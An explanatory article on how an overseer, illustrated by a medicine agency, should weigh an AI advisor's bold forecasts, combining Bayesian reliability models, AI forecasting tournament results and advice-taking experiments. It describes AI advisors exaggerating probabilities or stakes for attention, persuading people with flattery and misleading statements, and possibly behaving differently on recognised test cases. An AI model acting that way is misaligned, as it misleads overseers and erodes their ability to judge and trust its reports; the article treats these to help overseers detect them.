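# How overseers should update trust in an AI advisor that makes bold predictions

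## What the overseer has to decide

Much of the advice people take from AI systems consists of predictions, such as that a bill will pass, a borrower will default or a factory will miss its deliveries. The overseer is the person or body that receives the advice, decides what to do about it and sets how far to rely on the AI system, here called the advisor. Most predictions give an overseer little trouble because they match what everyone expected. A bold prediction, one whose probability is far from what informed people would otherwise say, is harder. The overseer has to decide how far to believe the claim and how far to trust the advisor, often months before anyone can tell whether the claim was right. The methods for doing so come from probability theory, the statistics of grading weather forecasters, and tournaments in which people (and now machines) compete to predict the news.

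### A supplier that may fail

A public agency buys medicines for hospitals. One company makes an antibiotic that the hospitals use every day, and the agency wants to know whether that company will fail within six months. The agency's analysts first estimate a 10% chance, based on how often comparable suppliers have failed. The agency then asks its AI advisor, which estimates 60%.

The analysts' 10% is the reference forecast, the probability on record before the advisor gives its own forecast. Here it comes from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar cases, but it could also come from a crowd of forecasters or the price on a betting market. The question's resolution comes six months later, when someone determines whether the supplier failed, using criteria the agency set at the start (for example, that the company has entered insolvency proceedings by a named date).

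The overseer has to decide how likely the failure is, how reliable the advisor is, and what the agency should do. Asking only whether the advisor is right combines these questions, even though their answers can conflict.

In an invented example, a standby contract with a second maker costs €1 million and would cover the gap completely, while a shortage that catches the agency unprepared costs €20 million. The contract is then worth buying if the probability of failure is above 5%. The agency's estimate was already 10% before it consulted the advisor, so it should have signed by then. If the contract costs €14 million, the break-even probability is 70%, and the agency should not buy it even if it fully accepts the advisor's estimate of 60%. The advisor's answer can change the decision only when the break-even probability is between 10% and 60%, as with a €4 million contract, which breaks even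 at 20%.

Trust is the overseer's probability, for a given kind of question, that the advisor's reports track the truth. The supplier can survive even if the advisor deserves a great deal of trust, since a 60% forecast of failure leaves a 40% chance of survival. The simplest way to get from trust to a belief about the supplier is a weighted average. An overseer with 30% trust gives the advisor's 60% forecast a weight of 0.3 and the reference forecast of 10% a weight of 0.7, and arrives at 25%. That is above the 20% threshold, so the agency reasonably buys the €4 million contract even though it thinks the advisor is probably unreliable. But this calculation is too simple because it treats trust as fixed, when a claim of 60% may itself be a reason to trust the advisor more or less.

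Even a well-founded probability does not fully settle a decision. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. The agency might help by paying the supplier's invoices early if the supplier is short of cash, but not if its factory is about to fail a safety inspection.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

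A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and swapping the two can change it. Suppose 90% of suppliers that go on to fail filed their accounts late, as did 10% of those that survive. If the agency's supplier files late, its probability of failing is 50%, not 90%. At the base rate of 10%, 100 of every 1,000 suppliers fail, and 90 of those filed late. Of the 900 that survive, 90 also filed late, so half of the 180 late filers fail.

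Odds make the same sum quicker. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For the late accounts it is 90% over 10%, or 9. The rule for updating is then a multiplication:

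odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

One to nine, times nine, gives even odds, which is the 50% that came out of the count.

An overseer can also use the rule in reverse, to work out how strong a forecast implies the advisor's evidence is. A forecast of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, and getting there from 1 to 9 takes a likelihood ratio of 13.5. So if an advisor starts from the same base rate and says 60%, its forecast implies that it has evidence 13.5 times as probable if the supplier is going to fail as if it is not. That is stronger evidence than the late accounts, so the overseer can reasonably ask what it might be.

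### Why boldness is awkward evidence

If the advisor had said 10%, as the analysts did, the agency would have learned almost nothing about it, then or later. Both forecasts would have given each outcome the same probability, so the likelihood ratio would have been 1 whatever happened to the supplier. Because the advisor said 60%, the outcome can favor one forecast over the other. Failure is six times as probable under the advisor's forecast as under the analysts'. Survival is 2.25 times as probable under the analysts' forecast (90%) as under the advisor's (40%).

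ForecastBench, a standing test of AI forecasters, shows how easily a forecaster can do well by agreeing with the market. It gives entrants the current market price on some of its questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it once the analysis adjusted for the number of entrants tested. A program that always copied the price would have finished ahead of all 442 without adding any information to what was already in the price.

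So only departures from the reference forecast can show that an advisor has something to add. But a departure has several possible causes. The advisor may have found a regulator's notice that the analysts missed, or it may have mistaken a routine refinancing for a sign of distress. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, grants that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability. Or the advisor's evidence may support 20%, and it reports 60% to get attention. The overseer sees the same 60% in each case. The outcome is only limited help in telling them apart, because one supplier in ten fails anyway, and when it does, even an exaggerated forecast looks insightful.

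Strategic boldness is the gamble of reporting a more extreme probability than the advisor's evidence supports, because this can win the advisor rank, attention or reputation. The habit can develop without anyone choosing it if a developer keeps whichever versions of a system impress people, and people remember striking predictions that come true. Whether boldness benefits the advisor depends on how the overseer grades forecasts and on what a contest between advisors rewards.

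The other way to gain unearned trust is importance inflation, which means overstating the stakes of a claim so that it gets more attention or action than it deserves. An advisor might honestly give a 10% probability that the supplier will fail, but add that a failure would leave every hospital in the country without antibiotics, when two other makers could fill the orders within a fortnight. In the example above, this would be like telling the agency that a shortage costs €200 million when it costs €20 million, which lowers the break-even probability for the €4 million contract from 20% to 2%. The overseer would not discover the exaggeration from the question's resolution, because the question was only whether the supplier fails.

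### How good AI forecasters are now

An overseer who has no record for its own advisor can start from how well AI systems forecast in general, which has changed quickly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from July 2026, judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart, with the bots perhaps slightly better in finance and the people slightly better elsewhere. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. De Neufville reported that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot named laertes was in first place and AIs held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

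A single placing in a contest this size is noisy. Preseen's entry had dropped to fortieth in the early summer standings, and only two of the ten best-placed humans from spring were still in the top ten.

ForecastBench uses many more questions and compares AIs with superforecasters, people selected for exceptional forecasting records. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on an index where a perfect oracle would get 100 and someone who answers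 "fifty-fifty" to everything would get 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning a little over 61.

The comparison is weakest on the human side. The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the AIs are answering different ones. The institute adjusts for the difference statistically, but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AIs with a fixed snapshot of human performance. The objection is sound, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an obvious interest here.

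A separate series of tournaments, FutureEval, avoids the problem. Metaculus puts the same questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", in the same weeks, and hides the Pros' answers so that no bot can copy them. It then compares the pooled forecast of the ten best bots with the pooled forecast of the Pros. On a question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the Pros' probability. Zero means level, and a negative number means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the run of averages:

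| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots put, very roughly, 18% less probability than the Pros on what happened. At −0.26, the shortfall is about a quarter of one percent. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The spring result came from 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could still have had a modest lead.

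In the spring tournament, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the two groups' average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This matters for judging bold advisors, because someone who only counted wins would have thought the bots were well behind.

On questions of this kind, the best AI forecasters are level with the best people, but an agency's own advisor may not be. The summer score is for a team of ten selected bots, and when Wilson pooled all 274 bots, the score fell to −12.08. In the individual rankings, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot. A general-purpose model with a simple prompt is weaker than the specialised systems, though Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates the lag at only about six months.

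A newer version of a model does not always forecast better. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran many models on the same prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points while its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.6. The error margins overlap, so GPT-5.1 may not be better, but nobody could have inferred an improvement from the version number. An overseer does best to treat a new model version as a new advisor until its record shows otherwise.

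### Where the record is thick and where it is thin

Nearly all this evidence concerns questions that specify a date and can be answered within months. Typical FutureEval questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Because hundreds of such questions get resolved, an advisor's track record builds up quickly.

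An overseer has little evidence for judging forecasts of distant events. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can score the forecasts for fourteen years, and all three forecasters could be making the same mistake.

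In the same essay, Scott Alexander acts as an overseer when he asks the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement had put money and energy into that goal. The systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He dismissed the forecasts, saying that the question was outside what such systems are probably good at, and conceded that this was "a bad look". He may well have been right about what they are good at, but anyone would give the same reason for dismissing an unwelcome forecast. An overseer should therefore decide what an advisor's record covers before asking the question.

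Good forecasters, both human and machine, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander recounts that in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI did solve one. An advisor that had said 60% would have looked reckless compared with that reference forecast, which turned out to be badly off.

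There is also little evidence of how well AI systems answer conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions, which are about what difference an action makes, are even harder because no one can observe what would have happened without the action. The institute is therefore turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

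The medicine agency needs answers to both kinds of question. The first is whether the supplier will fail within six months. This is the familiar kind of yes-or-no question with a deadline, although there is less public information about a mid-sized drug maker than about Tesla. The second is whether the supplier will fail if the agency moves a third of its orders elsewhere. This question is conditional and also causal, since losing the orders might itself make the company fail. A good record on the first kind of question is only weak grounds for trusting the advisor on the second.

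## How people trust confident AI advice when nobody keeps score

The medicine agency must wait six months for an outcome to compare with the advisor's 60% forecast. Until then, the overseer has only the forecast, the reasons given for it and the impression they make. Experiments on advice-taking show how people behave in this position and what a better procedure would have to correct.

### Five conversations with an advisor

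In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. People in a trial run got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message and answered them again.

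The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four questions it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table gives the share of people who ended up with the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

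| Participants | Advisor right on all four earlier questions | Right on half | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Sure of their answer, with feedback, AI advisor | 90% | 55% | not tested |
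| Sure of their answer, with feedback, human advisor | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The top two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 undergraduates. The middle two come from an experiment that gave feedback to a random subset of its 420 undergraduates. The last two come from 263 adults recruited online.

When people got feedback, they relied much more on the advisor that had been right, but without feedback the advisor's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% is small enough to be chance, so it shows only that people could not tell a bad advisor from a good one, not that they preferred the bad one.

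The 67% who deferred to the advisor on the fifth question made a reasonable choice, even though the advisor was always wrong on that question in that experiment and they gave up a correct answer they had held with about 95% confidence. They had just learned that two of the four earlier answers they had felt sure of were wrong, while the advisor had been right about all four. Following an advisor that has been wrong four times out of four is much harder to defend, yet 61% of the unsure participants did so even after feedback had shown them every error.

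Those people followed that advisor's recommendations even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. An overseer can therefore hold a low opinion of an advisor and still do what it recommends. Participants also could not tell whether the advisor was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

People without feedback still noticed some of the advisor's errors. In the experiment with 420 students, when they initially disagreed with the advisor on the early questions, they accepted 81% of the true answers it argued for but only 48% of the false ones. Yet rejecting false answers had not led them to distrust the advisor by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

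### Starting trust, and what errors do to it

To compare the AI with human advisors, the researchers paired some participants with each other and told one person in each pair which answer to argue for. They told the participants receiving advice only that they were talking to "an advisor", but 94% of those advised by the AI guessed that it was an AI. Across all five questions, the AI led people to its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisors. The AI was already ahead on the first question, before either kind of advisor had a track record.

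Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and "is lost rather than gained". That is mostly right, but their results suggest that a confirmed record adds some trust. Among people who were sure and correct, the advisor that had always been right persuaded 38% without feedback and 67% with it. In the comparison with humans, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% on questions with the same mix of true and false positions, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

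Human advisors gained almost nothing from being right. One likely reason is that they explained correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

In earlier research, *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, while *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The newer experiments show some of both, since people started out favouring the AI and marked it down sharply when it erred. They still rated the AI that was right half the time about as highly as the human advisors, so its errors removed its advantage but didn't make people avoid it.

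Aversion may be the more serious danger for an overseer of forecasts once outcomes arrive. The students' questions had definite answers, so feedback showed whether the advisor was right. But if the supplier survives, that doesn't show that 60% was a bad forecast, and an overseer who counts every such outcome as an error will drop a good advisor.

### Which tactics worked

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against human ones. Flattery was the best predictor of success. When the AI's opening message flattered the participant, the odds that the participant would come to agree were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened. Misleading statements were also associated with success, and appeals to authority with failure. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so these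 results don't prove that flattery caused the agreement. Flattery also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5, the model in the comparison with humans, was still very persuasive. It flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

People who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder. Being sure of a correct answer helped most. At 90% initial confidence, the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence the difference was only about one point, which is discouraging for people who consult an AI because they do not know the answer.

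These conversations were short and took place in a single sitting. Participants had no stake in the questions and earned nothing for being right. An official with €4 million to spend might be more careful. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy did not remove a related effect, even when the advice was wrong.

### Confidence as a sign of competence

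When an advisor gives a probability, people tend to read an extreme one as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The students tended to prefer the other advisor, who was overconfident.

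Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident advisor, even though both advisors called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly. In one of the experiments, confidence also affected how many correct calls students believed each advisor had made. An advisor can therefore gain from strategic boldness even when the overseer has seen the outcomes, if the overseer relies on memory instead of counting.

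Confidence hurts a speaker's credibility when the listener catches a clear mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the designs in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. Forty-eight students read a transcript in which a key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. Another 103 participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. They preferred the confident witness at first, but preferred the hesitant one after learning that both had made a mistake about something else.

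MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know*, argue that people assume confidence is justified until they have evidence about whether it is. Once they have that evidence, adults judge a source by how well its confidence matches its accuracy. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds consider confidence and accuracy separately, but not how well the two match.

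### When checking costs something

If that explanation is right, whether bluster works should depend on whether people get feedback. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested this by asking 377 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen the whole body, suggested a ten-pound range and stated a confidence in it. In the team's preceding study, which used the same task, stated confidence averaged 95% for confident advisors and 30% for hesitant ones. Both groups included advisors who were right on all five photographs and advisors who were wrong on all five. The study measured influence as how far people moved from their own estimate towards the advisor's, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

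When people weren't told whether the advisor had been right, confident advisors moved them 93% of the way toward the advisor's answer and hesitant ones 60%, whether or not the advisors were accurate. When people were told after each photograph, accurate advisors moved them 82% of the way and inaccurate ones 53%, and confidence made no significant difference.

A third group could give up one ticket in a prize lottery to get feedback. Only 35% of those with a confident advisor did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence thus made people less likely to get the feedback that would have shown it was unwarranted. Among people who never got feedback, confident advisors had about twice the influence of hesitant ones, while among those who did, confidence made no difference. But people chose whether to get feedback, so those who did may have been more careful to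 begin with.

These participants earned more lottery tickets for more accurate estimates, so they had a reason to get the answer right, unlike the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Lack of motivation alone therefore does not explain misplaced trust.

Choosing a thoughtful overseer may not solve the problem either. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. But in one of Price and Stone's experiments, the people who most enjoyed effortful thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident advisor.

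### What an AI's wording leaves out

An AI advisor's wording can express more confidence than the underlying model assigns to its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and judge from that alone how likely its answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these judgements with the probability the model assigned to its answer internally, which users do not normally see.

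One test compared confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer with confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. By chance, the correct answer would get the higher confidence 50% of the time. It did so 75 to 78% of the time using the models' internal probabilities, but only 59 to 60% of the time using readers' judgements. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about their reliability, but little of it reached readers.

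Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also had much less faith in an answer that began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Models often do not provide such wording by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which language models hedged little and their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the explanation's quality.

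Steyvers and colleagues tested models that are now old, so the gap may be different for current ones. The effect of length depends on readers, so there is less reason to expect it to have changed. The medicine agency avoids part of the problem by asking its advisor for a number. But a number can be exaggerated too, and three pages of fluent reasoning about the supplier's debts would probably make 60% feel better supported even if the reasoning was poor.

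### When a person passes the advice on

Senior officials at the agency may hear the AI's forecast only through an analyst. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide their trust between a human advisor and an AI in such an arrangement. In a simulation, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human advisor. In some versions the advisor overlooked an invalid course, and then either an AI assistant caught the mistake or, in versions without AI, the advisor found it in a rule book. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

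People who saw the human advisor make a mistake trusted that advisor less and were less willing to use them again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. Whether the advisor had asked the AI to check or the AI was monitoring automatically made no detectable difference, though a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

Kim and colleagues infer from the trust ratings that people held the human responsible; they did not ask participants about blame directly. The AI in their simulation was also never wrong. If people react the same way when the AI makes the error, an overseer will mistakenly lose trust in the analyst who relayed a bad forecast and keep trusting the AI that produced it.

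### Judging an advisor before the outcome

People can sometimes tell good advisors from bad without feedback. Jones and colleagues had expected their own participants to do this, and they discuss two earlier experiments in which people did. In Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people estimated the dates of historical events after seeing an advisor's guess and range. An advisor who dates the United States Constitution to 1450 is plainly unreliable, as is one whose range covers nine centuries. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as the people are usually right themselves. Jones and colleagues ruled out this method by choosing questions so that participants were wrong on half of the first four and the advisor agreed with them on half.

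Checking whether advice sounds absurd, or whether it matches the overseer's own view, does little to help an overseer judge a bold prediction. A predicted 60% chance of failure does not sound absurd even when it is wrong, and an overseer who trusts only advisors who agree with them will reject every bold prediction, including the sound ones.

Outcomes that are known quickly are a more dependable basis for trust. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Sah and colleagues, people's trust followed the advisor's accuracy, though imperfectly, when they learned the answers straight away. When they did not, their trust could follow the advisor's manner instead. The agency cannot find out any sooner whether the supplier will become insolvent, but it can ask the advisor now for predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as whether the supplier's next three deliveries will arrive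 on time. Accurate delivery predictions would be limited evidence that the advisor can predict insolvency, but better evidence than how convincing the advisor sounds.

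## Updating on a surprising claim before the outcome is known

When the advisor puts a 60% chance on a supplier failure that the analysts put at 10%, the overseer has reason to think the supplier is more likely to fail than before. The overseer also has reason to trust the advisor less, because a good advisor rarely disagrees so widely with a sound base rate. How much to revise each belief depends on the other, so the overseer has to work out both revisions together.

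*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways to revise trust, outcome-based and belief-based updating. Outcome-based updating compares reports with what happened. For example, the maker of a pregnancy test counts how many of the women who test positive turn out to be pregnant. Belief-based updating compares a report with what the listener already believes, before anyone knows the truth. Someone who hears a stranger say that the Earth is flat may become slightly more willing to believe it and much less willing to believe the stranger. For the next six months, the agency can either update its trust in this way or leave it unchanged.

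### One report with two possible explanations

The simplest model of belief-based updating comes from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, which deals with faulty laboratory equipment. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain and each arrow runs from an influence to what it influences. Here the circles are the hypothesis (the supplier will fail), reliability (the advisor knows what it is talking about), and the report (the advisor warns of failure). The hypothesis and reliability each have an arrow to the report. No arrow joins them to each other, because a drug maker's solvency normally has no bearing on whether an AI system is reliable. The overseer sees only the report and has to use it to update beliefs about both the hypothesis and the advisor's reliability.

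Bovens and Hartmann assume that a reliable source is always right, and that an unreliable source ignores the facts and asserts the claim at a fixed rate, *a*. If *a* is 0.5, the unreliable source's reports are as random as coin tosses.

Let *h* be the overseer's probability for the claim before the report, and *t* the overseer's trust. A warning can then come about in two ways. Either the advisor is reliable and the supplier really is going to fail, which has probability *h* × *t*, or the advisor is unreliable and happened to issue a warning, which has probability (1 − *t*) × *a*. Trust after the warning is the share of the total that involves a reliable advisor:

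trust afterwards = *ht* / [*ht* + (1 − *t*)*a*]

The claim is true in every case of the reliable kind, and in a fraction *h* of the cases where the warning was luck:

belief afterwards = [*ht* + *h*(1 − *t*)*a*] / [*ht* + (1 − *t*)*a*]

Suppose the agency starts with trust of 0.70, takes *a* to be 0.5, and uses the analysts' 10% for *h*. The claim then raises the probability of failure to 39% and lowers trust to 0.32. Trust falls whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, meaning that an uninformed source is more likely to make the claim than the claim is to be true. Belief in the claim still rises if the overseer started with some trust in the advisor and some doubt about the claim.

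The assumption that reliable sources never err is too strict for forecasting. Under that assumption, trust drops to zero and stays there if the supplier survives. An overseer who fully trusted the advisor would also have to treat the failure as certain after a warning, even though the advisor's forecast was only 60%.

### Letting a reliable advisor make mistakes

We can fix this by assuming that a reliable advisor is right 90% of the time, so it warns about 90% of the suppliers that will fail and 10% of those that won't. Everything else stays the same.

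Out of 1,000 situations like the agency's, the advisor is reliable in 700. The supplier fails in 70 of those, and the advisor warns of failure in 63. The supplier survives in the other 630, and the advisor wrongly warns of failure in 63 of them. In the remaining 300 situations, the advisor is unreliable and warns half the time, in 15 of the 30 where the supplier fails and 135 of the 270 where it survives.

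| Situations in which the advisor warns | Supplier fails | Supplier survives |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor is reliable | 63 | 63 |
| Advisor is unreliable | 15 | 135 |

The agency has heard a warning, so it is in one of these 276 situations. The supplier fails in 78 of them, or 28%. The advisor is reliable in 126 of them, so trust falls from 0.70 to 0.46. The agency should therefore consider a supplier failure nearly three times as likely as before, even though the advisor is probably unreliable. A 28% chance of failure still justifies the €4 million standby contract, which breaks even at 20%.

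These models assume that an advisor makes plain assertions, but the agency's advisor gave a probability, so treating "60%" as a warning is a simplification. It is a reasonable one here. In the top row of the table, the supplier fails half the time, so a warning from an advisor known to be reliable would put the agency's estimate of the chance of failure at 50%. If reliable advisors were right 93% of the time instead of 90%, that estimate would be 60%.

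Six months later the agency will know which column applies. If the supplier fails, the advisor is reliable in 63 of 78 cases, and trust rises to 0.81. If the supplier survives, the advisor is reliable in 63 of 198 cases, and trust falls to 0.32. Trust can therefore end up well above its starting level, even though the warning initially lowered it.

### How often an uninformed advisor would make the same claim

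Those results assumed that an advisor with no knowledge would warn about half of all suppliers. Changing this fraction, *a*, greatly changes what the overseer should conclude.

| Rate at which an uninformed advisor warns (*a*) | Probability of failure after the warning | Trust after the warning | Trust if the supplier fails | Trust if the supplier survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
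| 0.5 | 28% | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

In the bottom row, a correct warning does not raise trust in the advisor. An uninformed advisor that warns about 90% of all suppliers will have warned about 90% of those that fail, the same share as a reliable advisor. A false alarm is evidence that the advisor is uninformed, because a reliable one raises few of them. If an advisor might be the kind that warns about almost everything, each warning it gives can therefore lower trust in it a lot but cannot raise it.

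The top row shows the opposite case. If ignorant advisors hardly ever warn, a warning is a sign that the advisor has found something, so trust rises from 0.70 to 0.81 before anyone knows whether the warning is right. If it turns out to be a false alarm, trust returns to 0.70, because reliable and unreliable advisors raise false alarms equally often.

Habitual boldness should earn little credit because the credit depends on 0.9 divided by *a*, which is 9 for an advisor that seldom makes bold predictions and 1 for one that always does. An advisor that predicts disaster every week will sometimes be right, and people will remember it. Someone who looks only at the successful prediction can't tell which ratio applies.

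The agency can roughly estimate *a* without waiting for any supplier to fail by asking the advisor about a hundred comparable suppliers. At a 10% base rate, the reliable advisor described above would warn about 18 of them, nine correctly and nine by mistake. If this one warns about 60, most of its warnings cannot be based on knowledge. The agency could also invent some suppliers with unremarkable accounts and see how often the advisor still warns of a crisis. An AI system may well recognise an artificial case and behave differently, so a low warning rate on invented suppliers would be less informative than a high one.

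### Allowing for systematic error

In the models so far, an advisor's claims are at worst uninformative, but a claim can also be evidence for its opposite. For example, if a software fault swapped the labels "solvent" and "insolvent" in the advisor's data, its warning about a supplier would be evidence that the supplier was safe.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for this. It describes a source by its accuracy, *x*, which is the probability that the source reports the truth, whatever the truth is. A source with *x* = 1 is always right, one with *x* = 0.5 is guessing, and one with *x* = 0 is always wrong. The overseer doesn't know *x*, so they spread probability over its possible values. Trust is the average of *x*, weighted by those probabilities, and is written *m* below.

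Von Sydow and colleagues set out the two updates. For the claim, the overseer treats the source as if its accuracy were exactly *m*:

belief afterwards = *hm* / [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)]

To update trust in the source, the overseer calculates how probable the report would have been at each possible accuracy *x*. If the overseer gave the claim probability *h* beforehand, a source of accuracy *x* would assert it with probability *hx* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *x*). The overseer multiplies the weight on each *x* by this probability, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A surprising claim shifts weight from high accuracies to low ones.

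Most of the published simulations start with a Beta(2,1) distribution over the source's accuracy, which weights each accuracy in proportion to its value. The average accuracy is two thirds, with a 25% chance that the source is worse than a coin toss. This describes a listener who is inclined to trust the source but recognizes that it may be unreliable.

With *h* at 10%, one warning raises the probability of failure to 18%, since (0.1 × 0.667) / (0.1 × 0.667 + 0.9 × 0.333) = 0.18. Average trust falls from 0.67 to 0.55, and the chance that the advisor is worse than a coin toss rises from 25% to 43%. Average trust then becomes 0.75 if the supplier fails and 0.50 if it survives.

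Trust here means something slightly different from trust in the Bovens and Hartmann model, where it was the probability that the advisor is reliable, so the 0.55 and the earlier 0.46 don't conflict. In both cases, trust falls when the overseer hears the surprising claim, then rises or falls further when the outcome is known.

### When the advisor repeats itself

Suppose the agency asks again a month later, and again a month after that, and each time the advisor looks at new information and warns of failure. The agency could update after each report and carry the results forward, so that 18% and 0.55 become the starting point for the second warning. This method gives strange answers, but most uses of Olsson's model have followed it because it keeps the computation small.

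The table compares three ways of handling the same reports. In each case, the overseer starts with a 10% probability that the supplier will fail. An "all-clear" is a report that the supplier will survive.

| Reports from the advisor | Updating trust one report at a time | Weighing all the reports together | Trust fixed at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Two warnings | 21% | 25% | 31% |
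| Three warnings | 19% | 31% | 47% |
| A warning, then an all-clear | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| An all-clear, then a warning | 13% | 10% | 10% |

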